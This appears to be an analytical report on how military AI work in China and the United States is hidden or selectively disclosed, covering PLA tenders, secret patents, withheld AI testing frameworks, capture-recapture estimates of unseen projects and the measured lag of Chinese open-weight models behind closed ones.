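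Finding a quiet submarine with AI is much harder. Perhaps no supplier can do it, or one may deliver software that works on recorded data but fails at sea. If anything, asking for something this difficult is evidence that the PLA did not have it when it wrote the request, or was unhappy with what it had. The PLA also asked for a system to analyse the underwater environment of the whole world with the help of satellite data, which sounds more like a long-term goal than something it expected a supplier to deliver.

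Newer technology can also make a request obsolete. The GLM models that a PLA buyer wanted in October 2024 are now badly out of date. The notice doesn't show whether the unit installed them and later moved on to something better, or cancelled the purchase when a better model came out.

The PLA's success rate can't be reliably estimated by dividing CSET's 2,857 awards by its 9,000 requests, which gives about a third. One purchase can generate several requests, some awards had no competitive tender, and the award collection lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023. The PLA may also sign contracts without announcing them. Even a correct figure would only show how often the PLA found a supplier, not how often it got a working product.

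Probasco and colleagues base their case on the breadth and detail of the requests, which they think show what the PLA cares about whether or not the products worked. In a related article that The Decoder summarises, the same three researchers add that rapid experiments will help the PLA learn even if individual systems fail. This is plausible. If only one request in 20 led to something useful, 9,000 requests would still yield 450 useful results, or perhaps half that after removing duplicates. These rates are invented, but they show why doubts about any single tender do little to weaken a claim about thousands of them.

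The detail in the purchasing records also makes them fairly strong evidence. People in the PLA had to decide how many languages the deepfake library needed and find the money for it, while a general can give a speech about "intelligent warfare" without doing either. The PLA's interest in submarines also fits what analysts know from other sources about China's fear of the American fleet.

Still, a small budget is a weak sign of commitment, and a long list of interests does not show which ones come first. Public tenders show where the PLA wants outside help. It may have no reason to advertise even an important project if a state-owned conglomerate or one of its own laboratories is already handling it. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requests about targeting in space were shorter and vaguer than the others. Those jobs may have been simpler to describe. But if the PLA writes less about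 work it wants to protect, the most detailed requests may be for its less sensitive projects.

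## How do governments keep AI research out of the public record?

Governments can keep research from reaching the public record, which lowers the disclosure rate. They can also leave a record in place but make it hard for outsiders to find or open, which lowers the outsiders' coverage rate. China and the United States have done both and account for most of the documented cases.

### Classification and refusal

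Classification bars people without a security clearance from seeing certain information, and sometimes from learning that a project exists. Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (2018) still revealed part of one classified American programme. More than half a dozen sources described research on AI that would spot preparations for a missile launch and track mobile launchers. The research included a pilot project on North Korea, which can hide its mobile missiles in tunnels, forests and caves. One official said the military was already testing an early prototype.

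The Pentagon's budget documents contained a few details in dense jargon, including a plan to extend the launcher work to the rest of the "4+1 problem sets", meaning China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. The government wanted to more than triple the budget of one of the classified programmes, to $83 million. That would pay for about 320 of the PLA's public AI contracts at the average price in CSET's collection.

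Comparable detail about a classified Chinese AI programme is hard to find, but there is some evidence of how the PLA handles secret purchases. The South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets* describes a firm that ran tenders for military equipment and stored many confidential documents on unprotected computers. The PLA barred its units from signing new contracts with the firm.

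Officials can also withhold information that nobody has classified. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with AI, was never a secret. Google worked on it until staff protests led the company to pull out. When The Intercept asked for documents about Google's part, the Defense Department found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them.

The department said some pages contained trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal details, which the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold. To withhold the whole set, it relied on a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information". The law's examples are mostly physical, such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. In a December 2018 memo, Pentagon official Lisa Hershman argued that facts about Maven, "individually or in the aggregate", would help an adversary find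 weaknesses in the military's use of AI. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, doubted that none of the pages could be released. He said a blanket refusal saves an agency the work of reviewing them.

The public knew what Maven was for and who had helped to build it, but not which 38 classes of object it looked for or how often it raised false alarms. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how well it worked.

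### Review before publication

Military and intelligence agencies commonly review what their staff want to publish, and outsiders can rarely compare the published text with the original. One exception was a Chinese political speech, though it was not about AI. In July 2013 Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo about making China a maritime power, and the state news agency Xinhua published only a summary. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, staff at Xiamen University accidentally put the full speech online. The summary had left out Xi's call to modernise the navy faster, so a reader could have concluded that the strategy had no naval side.

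In June 2026 the White House stopped the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, from publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI to stop while the administration carried out a new executive order. They also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. This account relies on unnamed sources, but Senator Ted Budd took it seriously enough to write to two White House officials, in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

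CAISI stopped publishing but kept testing models internally, so anyone who measured its research by its public reports would have wrongly concluded that the research had stopped.

### Secret patents

Patent offices normally publish applications, but many countries make an exception for inventions with military uses. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. The office then grants no patent until the government lifts the order. More than 5,000 orders are in force, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists has obtained from the office. The figures don't show how many concern AI.

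The law applies to private inventors as well as government laboratories. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had invented. The government withdrew it after he and his university protested publicly. An inventor who works for a defence contractor has much less reason to protest, so the known cases are probably not typical.

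China keeps "national defence patents" secret under a separate system. In 2017, Chinese media reported that the PLA had declassified and published more than 2,000 of them so that civilian companies could use the technology. After a release like that, an analyst who counts patents by publication date could mistake years of old inventions for a burst of new ones.

### Names that hide the military

A paper can be published openly without disclosing the military's part in it. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, a 2018 study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Alex Joske identified scientists from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) who had worked with foreign universities while claiming to come from civilian-sounding institutes that did not exist. The "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute" was a cover name for the PLA's Information Engineering University, and the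 "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology" was one for the university that trains the Rocket Force's engineers.

Someone who counts papers by their authors' stated affiliations would count this work as civilian. But once an analyst works out what a cover name stands for, a search for that name brings up the papers published under it. Inside China, PLA units also go by five-digit numbers, such as Unit 61716, which works on psychological warfare against Taiwan. These numbers hide what a unit does but not that it belongs to the military.

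Buyers can also disguise themselves. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, examines Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips, worth about $1.7 million. The buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies.

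### The disappearance of "military-civil fusion"

Beijing has also renamed its policy of bringing civilian expertise into the armed forces. The phrase "military-civil fusion" was common in Chinese policy documents after Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Xi seems to have last used the phrase in public in 2019. It does not appear in the outlines of the five-year plans that China issued in March 2021 and March 2026.

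The article argues that Beijing hid its policy of military-civil fusion (MCF) and kept pursuing it. The Communist Party's charter still listed MCF among its strategies after a revision in 2022, and the commission that runs it in Shandong province was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 barely mentions MCF. In an appendix, the province promised a separate plan for its "deep development" but never released it. A laboratory co-founded by the PLA Navy Submarine Academy replaced "Maritime MCF" in its name with "Applied Marine Science and Technology" and kept working on undersea warfare. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) had already found companies obscuring the name of a state investment fund for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

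Chinese organisations had a clear reason to drop the phrase "military-civil fusion" (MCF). In May 2020 President Trump suspended entry for students and experts connected to any organisation that took part in the MCF strategy, so American officials had grounds to turn away researchers from a laboratory with "MCF" in its name.

The evidence that the policy survived is strong. Provincial governments kept offices and staff for it, and CSET's award notices show hundreds of companies with no declared state ownership supplying the PLA in 2023 and 2024. It is less clear how much of the change was concealment. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the phrase's decline "unclear", and officials partly replaced the phrase. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi called for stronger "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", which has much of the same meaning. The renamed laboratory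 and the unreleased Guangdong plan look like attempts to hide something, but the policy would presumably not still be in the party charter if the government wanted to hide all of it.

Whatever the motive, an analyst who tracked the policy in open sources by searching for its name would have found fewer and fewer mentions while civilian firms were winning military AI contracts.

### Work that nobody has to report

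Some research stays out of the record because no rule requires anyone to report it. American civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the latest inventory, released on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 active or planned uses, 70% more than the last one from the Biden administration. The uses include a system to predict misconduct by new prisoners and tests of AI for controlling nuclear reactors. Most descriptions are only a sentence long.

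The White House budget office set the rules for this inventory in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, which exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. We can therefore learn almost nothing about military AI from the 3,611 uses. An inventory of uses would also miss research that has not reached a planned use, even at the agencies it covers. Where reporting is voluntary, a state can stop reporting, as China largely did with the international ranking of supercomputers.

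The American government doesn't have to report on its testing of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, either. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it asked companies to give it access to these models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for the reviews by 1 August. Three days later it told a handful of companies that it would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part.

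Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) notes that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to the most important documents, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement in September.

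Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) uses the government's own list to describe the withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model before its release.

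The government's reasons for withholding the AI safety framework changed. In August, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds for the tests were classified but the framework was not. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* quoted a White House spokesperson as saying that the administration was not obliged to "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for classified national security information. Either officials had classified some of it since August, or the earlier description was incomplete.

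### Documents that disappear

On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon took 25 years of weapons test reports off its public website. The reports were unclassified, but readers now need a military access card. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the official reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

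Few of these reports concerned AI, but they showed whether the equipment worked, which papers and purchasing notices usually can't show. Defence officials also blocked the public release of a yearly report on the F-35 fighter by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Congress requires the report, and the office had published it every year for more than two decades.

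In China, the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied disappeared from the web before February 2026. It isn't publicly known who removed them or why. Someone may have decided that the requests revealed too much, or a purchasing site may clear old notices.

The PLA kept publishing tenders, though. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on notices from 2023 to 2026, including a May 2025 request from a PLA laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States restricts companies from exporting to China. This kind of monitoring was still possible in April 2026, when they published their findings. Analysts can still build a collection by saving notices as they appear, but they cannot go back for the ones they missed.

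Chinese military publications have also become less available to the public. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) reports that *China Military Science*, one of the PLA's two most authoritative journals, appears to have stopped releasing its issues publicly. The air force and navy newspapers went offline several years ago. In February 2025, Chinese regulators issued rules against spreading undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons development and testing. Morris thinks the rules have had a chilling effect, but says it is too early to measure it.

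### How China closed its databases to foreigners

CNKI, the database that held most of the security forces' AI papers, cut off part of its collection for foreign users on 1 April 2023. They lost access to doctoral and master's theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). The main journal database stayed open at first. CSET said it had received notice of changes to its own access in March.

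Other services restricted foreign access at about the same time. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* reported that Qichacha, a database of company records, now required a Chinese phone number, and that its rival Tianyancha opened only from internet addresses in mainland China. Some foreign users also lost access to Wind, a major source of financial data. These restrictions affected more than the study of papers, because analysts had used company records to find out who owns the PLA's suppliers.

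A May 2023 Wall Street Journal report, quoted at length in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023), linked the closures to American think tanks. People who had consulted with Chinese authorities said the internet regulator told data companies in March to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. These are nearly all the sources that open-source analysts use. The same people said the campaign had begun in earnest after reports based on public information alarmed senior officials. They mentioned work by CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), including 2019 testimony on the PLA and AI.

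For one of the reports, CSET's *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu went through 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms firms had published in 2020. Only 24 of the contracts were for identifiable AI chips. They covered 97 chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and none of the orders were for high-end Chinese chips. The researchers advised against an embargo on AI chips for China, but proposed basing export controls on what a chip can do instead of who buys it. Washington introduced controls of roughly that kind in October 2022. The timing doesn't show that the report caused them, but it is easy to see why Chinese officials objected to publishing records that could be used to support such controls.

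The think tanks' reports probably explain only part of the closures. In September 2022, China had begun to enforce new rules on exporting data, which gave companies a reason to cut off foreign customers regardless of what CSET had published. The account of officials' motives is also secondhand, from unnamed people who had spoken to the authorities.

Researchers could get around the restrictions by reaching some of the databases through a virtual private network, which makes a foreign computer appear to be in China, or by buying documents from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. These methods work for getting 50 papers but are much less useful for counting every AI paper from a decade, which takes bulk access and usually a licence. This may be one reason recent studies of PLA research are based on close reading of a hundred or so articles instead of counts of tens of thousands.

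American institutions have also made it harder to read about China. Morris notes that research centres with US government funding increasingly keep their studies of the PLA from the public. He wants the US government to reopen a service that used to give the public translations of foreign news and military writing.

### Are American programmes easier to see?

The United States has institutions that can force the government to explain itself, but they are better at revealing that a programme exists than what its researchers found.

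A lawsuit can reveal information even when a request for records fails. In the lawsuit over the testing framework, the government had to list each record it was withholding, with its date and a description. According to the list, the first message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were arranging early access to at least one model while they were still writing the rules. A foreign analyst has no similar way to make the PLA explain what happened to its tenders.

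But courts are slow. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", partly because Congress might have to decide on a related law by 30 September. The refusal came 12 weeks after the request. Judges can order officials to release documents, but FOIA has broad national security exemptions. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds for refusing.

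Congress has not had much more success in getting this information made public. Members complained about the testing framework, the halt to CAISI's reports and the missing weapons tests, but the framework and the tests stayed out of public view. They can learn about classified programmes in closed sessions but can't repeat what they hear.

Budgets show outsiders only an amount and a brief description. The $83 million for missile-hunting AI was in public documents, but a reader would have had to know Pentagon slang to work out which countries it concerned, and Reuters needed its sources to explain the research. Those sources probably had their own reasons to talk, as some officials thought the military was spending far too little on AI, and a story about a promising programme might have helped their case.

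The press can also reveal a document before a court does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models but not open ones, though it relied on unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models. Without the framework's text, readers couldn't tell which parts had been settled.

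The biggest difference between the United States and China may be what companies and their staff reveal. Google's employees protested publicly about Maven, and The Intercept obtained an internal email in which a sales executive wanted to keep the company "under the radar". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that his company had submitted its Astra model for government review, although nothing required him to say so. Staff at a Chinese military supplier would run a much greater risk if they did the same.

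Chinese sources sometimes reveal more technical detail than American ones, though. PLA tenders specified how far away a camera should detect a drone and how many aircraft a commander should control at once, while the Pentagon would not release one page about Google's work on Maven. Outsiders tend to learn an American programme's name, its cost and the arguments about it, whereas they may learn exactly what a Chinese unit wanted but nothing about the programme the work belonged to.

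The number of known refusals is a poor measure of secrecy. An American who gets a refusal can publish it and sue, so refusals in the United States leave records, while much of the withholding in China leaves no trace.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Some of this secrecy protects information that would help an adversary. AI systems that recognise objects can be fooled, and MIT students once got a Google image classifier to identify a plastic turtle as a rifle. Experts at RAND and elsewhere told Reuters that China and Russia would very probably try to trick a system that searched for missiles. If the Pentagon published Maven's 38 classes of object, an enemy could disguise its equipment as something the system did not look for. The list of classes, which The Intercept wanted, is therefore among the easiest information to justify withholding, but the same argument can't justify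 withholding all 5,000 pages.

If a government published its tests of frontier models, a company could train its model to pass them, and a detailed test of cyberattack skills might help an attacker. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the testing programme works. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes the same distinction, and argues that hiding even the definition of a "covered model" lets people suspect that the government approves some companies' models as a favour.

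The Pentagon's argument about combining scattered facts also has some merit. CSET combined scattered facts about the PLA in much the same way, using a language model to sort and translate thousands of routine notices. But the argument has no clear limit, since almost any document could be one piece of a larger picture. It is especially weak for reports that had been online for up to 25 years, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted them has surely kept copies. Removing them mostly affects journalists, researchers and soldiers. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding reports of weapons failures could lead to the deaths of service members.

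Secrecy can also hurt the state that imposes it by leading others to overestimate the threat it poses. CSET's Tessa Baker told The China Project that losing access to Chinese data could lead to exaggerated views of China's technology, based on hearsay. Morris expects the US government to keep assuming the worst about China's intentions. Both have an interest in the matter because their work depends on access, but the danger is plausible.

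Morris's own evidence for it is mixed. In war games where his American colleagues played China, some wanted to attack civilians early or even launch a nuclear first strike. He points out that this contradicts the PLA's published doctrine, which is more cautious. But the players could have read that doctrine, though it was old, so part of the problem was that they hadn't used it.

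## How does selective publication distort estimates of capability?

Selective publication can lead foreign analysts to underrate a navy that keeps its best work secret, or to overrate one whose researchers announce every prototype.

### The basic model

A short formula connects what analysts see with what a government's researchers do:

observed output = real output × disclosure rate × coverage rate

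Analysts count the observed output directly, and they can often measure the coverage rate by testing a search method on papers they know it should find. Schoeberl and colleagues tested their four methods on about 88,000 papers from top AI conferences. The keyword search found half of the papers and the trained model found 81%, but the model had an advantage because its training data included many of them.

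The number of published papers depends on how much research was done and how much of it was disclosed, and a count alone can't separate the two. CSET counted 55,336 AI papers by China's security forces. Those papers represent about 69,000 papers' worth of work if the forces disclosed 80% of their research, but almost 700,000 if they disclosed 8%. Both estimates assume that CSET found everything the forces published, so they are on the low side.

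The count does set a minimum, since the forces did at least the work they published. But this is a minimum number of papers, and one project can produce several. If each project produced five, the 55,336 papers would come from about 11,000 projects.

Poor coverage can distort estimates as much as secrecy can. Only 3,734 of the 55,336 papers appeared outside CNKI, so an English-only index would have included at most 7% of them. An analyst with access to CNKI can correct this error without learning anything new about Chinese secrecy.

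The error gets worse when analysts compare countries. Suppose American security forces had published 10,000 AI papers in the same decade, all in English. The English-only index would show them ahead of China's forces, 10,000 to 3,734, even though China's had published more than five times as many papers.

Selective publication can also distort trends. Suppose an army completes 100 AI projects one year and discloses 50% of them, then completes 120 the next year and discloses 40%. Analysts who find every disclosed project will count 50 and then 48, so they will report a 4% decline even though the number of completed projects grew by 20%.

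Analysts can just as easily mistake an increase in publication for an increase in buying. The PLA's AI-related award notices rose 20% between 2023 and 2024, but the same rise would have appeared without any extra buying if the PLA had published 50% of its awards in 2023 and 60% in 2024.

If the disclosure and coverage rates stay constant, the trend in the count is right even when the level is far too low. Analysts therefore tend to trust trends more than levels. This is reasonable when those rates are stable, but China has restricted foreign access to its databases since 2023 and tightened its rules on military information since 2025.

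### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A navy is more likely to withhold a method that finds submarines than one that finds typing errors. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of an item being missing depends on what the analyst wants to know about it. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses a single disclosure rate, as if the navy chose at random which projects to withhold.

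Suppose a navy has 1,000 AI projects, of which 200 produce something the fleet can use and 800 are ordinary. It publishes 5% of the useful projects and 60% of the ordinary ones, so outsiders can find 10 useful projects and 480 ordinary ones. An analyst who reads a random tenth of these would find about one useful project among 49 on average, and an analyst who reads all 490 would find ten. Both would conclude that about 2% of the navy's projects are useful, when the real figure is 20%, and the second would be more confident because of the larger sample.

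Analysts can correct for unpublished projects if they know what share each institution publishes and the choice of what to publish doesn't depend on the results. For example, if military hospitals publish 80% of their projects and missile institutes publish 10%, an analyst could count each published hospital project as 1.25 projects and each published missile project as ten. This doesn't work if the missile institutes publish only their dull projects, because the estimate would still leave out the interesting ones.

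The real Chinese data probably have some of this bias. Researchers at hospitals and other medical bodies co-wrote 12% of the security forces' AI papers. Army doctors usually have less to hide than missile engineers, so medicine probably made up a smaller share of the forces' actual AI research than of their published papers.

When analysts can't remove the bias, they can still show how much their estimate depends on their assumptions about it. In the navy example, ten published successes would mean 20 in total if the navy published half its successes and 500 if it published 2%, and analysts can't narrow that range from the published papers.

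### Estimating what nobody has seen

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch some fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check how many have marks. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

The same method can work with lists of projects. Suppose analysts find 400 military AI projects in papers and 300 in purchasing notices, with 60 projects on both lists. The papers therefore include 60 of the 300 projects in the notices, or 20%. If they also include 20% of all the projects, the total is 400 ÷ 0.20 = 2,000. The general formula is:

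estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap

The two lists together contain 640 different projects, so the method implies that another 1,360 have not been found. Chance alone gives the estimated total of 2,000 a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

The larger uncertainty comes from the method's assumption that being on one list makes a project neither more nor less likely to be on the other. A big project is more likely to produce both a paper and a tender, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the army publishes papers on its own laboratories' work and writes tenders only for jobs it gives to companies, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

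Analysts also have to recognise the same project on both lists, which is hard when a paper describes a network for detecting ships and the award notice lists only "a Certain Model Algorithm". If they miss 20 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000.

These problems appear in the study by Schoeberl and colleagues, where keywords found 2.49 million AI papers and the trained model found 2.71 million, including 55% of those the keywords had found. The formula gives a total of about 4.9 million. But 28% of the keyword results did not appear in any other method's results, and some of these were presumably not AI papers. Each non-AI paper makes the overlap look too small, which inflates the total. On the other hand, both methods use titles and abstracts, so both could miss an AI paper whose title and abstract are obscure.

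For secret research, capture-recapture has a worse flaw that better matching can't fix. It estimates only the number of projects that *could* have appeared on each list. Suppose the army in the first example also has 1,000 classified projects whose staff may not publish and whose managers never use public tenders. The lists still contain 400 and 300 projects, with 60 on both, so the estimate is still 2,000, although the real total is now 3,000. The estimate would be the same if there were 50,000 classified projects.

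Adding a third public list, such as patents or job advertisements, wouldn't help with projects kept off every public list. The method is still useful for estimating unreported work that could have left a trace in one kind of source but happened not to.

### Why estimates come out too low or too high

Secrecy and publication delays both lower estimates of capability. Cheung thinks one to two years pass between Chinese military experiments on distillation and their publication. If the amount of work in a field doubled every year, papers 18 months out of date would show only a little over a third of the current amount.

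Software is also hard to see from outside. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional advisory commission that little public information was available about AI systems in service with the PLA. He thought the PLA probably already used basic AI to sort intelligence, and warned that a secret breakthrough could someday surprise the United States.

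Stokes also gave reasons to expect the PLA to achieve less than it promises, including a lack of skilled staff, military departments that don't share information, and foreign controls on technology. China is the world's largest exporter of military drones, but he pointed out that a person may still be steering a drone at every moment. An analyst can therefore learn little about China's AI by counting drones.

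Other publishing habits raise estimates. Where promotion depends on the number of papers, a researcher has a reason to split one project into four papers. Laboratories and companies also want prestige, and can gain it by choosing which real results to publish. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with scores on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But the testing company Artificial Analysis, which chose its own benchmarks, ranked Kimi K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's selection was only mildly flattering, and it included 23 benchmarks on which Kimi K3 did not beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Still, an outsider who saw only Moonshot's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

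Governments may also exaggerate their capabilities to deter an enemy, as Cunningham's point about nuclear weapons implies. Foreign readers can also overestimate a country's capability by treating a plan as an achievement. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, finds this mistake in American debates about whether China is winning at AI. Qian says that people also confuse resources with capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power. The limit on Chinese AI is a shortage of advanced chips and memory, which extra electricity can't replace.

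Qian similarly argues that striking examples can mislead people about the overall pattern. A few well-known researchers have returned to China from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Qian attributes much of the fear of a hidden Chinese advantage to anxiety, and notes that Chinese models keep ranking behind on benchmarks. The benchmarks are good evidence against the view that China's released models are ahead, but weaker evidence against the worry that secret ones are, because they cover models that outsiders can test.

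### Which bias is stronger?

The best check on a claimed capability is an outside test. When a company releases a model, other people can compare the company's claims with their own results, and after several releases they will have some idea of how much the company tends to exaggerate. They can't test a sonar classifier that never leaves a PLA network.

When no test of a capability is available, considering the author's intended audience helps in judging the claim. An officer who writes in a Chinese military journal about the shortage of combat data has little obvious reason to make the PLA look weaker than it is. A television report on a swarm of 200 drones is more likely to be meant to impress people. Tenders are harder to exaggerate than speeches because buying costs money.

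The distortion also depends on what the analyst is estimating. Publication quotas inflate the number of papers, optimistic plans make people think that equipment is already in service, and secrecy hides the best results. An analyst could therefore overestimate how much AI research the PLA does and how many AI systems it uses, while underestimating the best system in its laboratories. These errors don't cancel out, because they are about different things.

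The public evidence on the PLA fits a mix of concealment and exaggeration better than either alone. Wang and colleagues found many papers on targeting but few signs of use in combat units, while the tenders showed interests that the papers barely mentioned. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large either bias is.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most widely used estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare released models rather than papers, which avoids the problems of quotas and unfulfilled plans. But a release is also a kind of publication, and companies choose what to release and when.

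Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The lag is the time between an open model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

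When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. Over the next 29 days, it grew by 29 days because no better open model came out. It would have grown by the same amount however much progress Moonshot's researchers had made that month.

The lag also doesn't measure how far the leader has moved on. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 368, but the lag would still have been 93 days if it had scored 500. Comparing scores is also imperfect, because the size of a gap depends on the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% less than Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index, but 28% less on Artificial Analysis' main index (47 against 65).

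Other testers have used different models and benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated the average lag for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (Z.ai), and found it similar overall to a model OpenAI had released six months before. CAISI finished this assessment in July, after the White House had told it to stop publishing such work, so the halt either ended or did not cover every model.

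Two other estimates concern cybersecurity, mainly the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The other is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
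| Edwards and Emberson | Average of leading open models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch AI's of six to seven come from different tests and different models, and Epoch AI published its figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The difference between them is therefore not good evidence that Chinese models are especially weak at hacking. CAISI tested the same model on cybersecurity and general ability, and found a smaller lag in cybersecurity. The lag also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

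None of these estimates is very precise. Epoch AI gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of about 152, with a range of 148 to 159. That range is wider than the average eight-point gap between open and closed models.

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons are similar at the moment because the best open models are Chinese. But American companies release open models too, and the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed American models by Raschka's method. A Chinese company could also have a closed model better than Kimi, which these estimates would miss. In Epoch AI's spring data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149, slightly less than Kimi K2.6, so leaving it out made no difference then.

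### What unreleased models do to the figures

Companies have a model for some time before they release it. If that delay is the same in both countries, the lag between releases equals the real one. Otherwise the real lag is:

real lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

A few delays are public. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. If those delays were typical, Raschka's three-month lag would become six and a half months. If American companies instead waited one month and Chinese companies four, the real lag would be zero. The known delays are probably not typical, since the o3 case is old and Zhipu may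 have finished its model well before announcing it.

There is better evidence of strong unreleased models at American companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, a basic measure of what they learn in the first stage of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that shared safety standards justified it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figures show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to OpenAI's next internal model.

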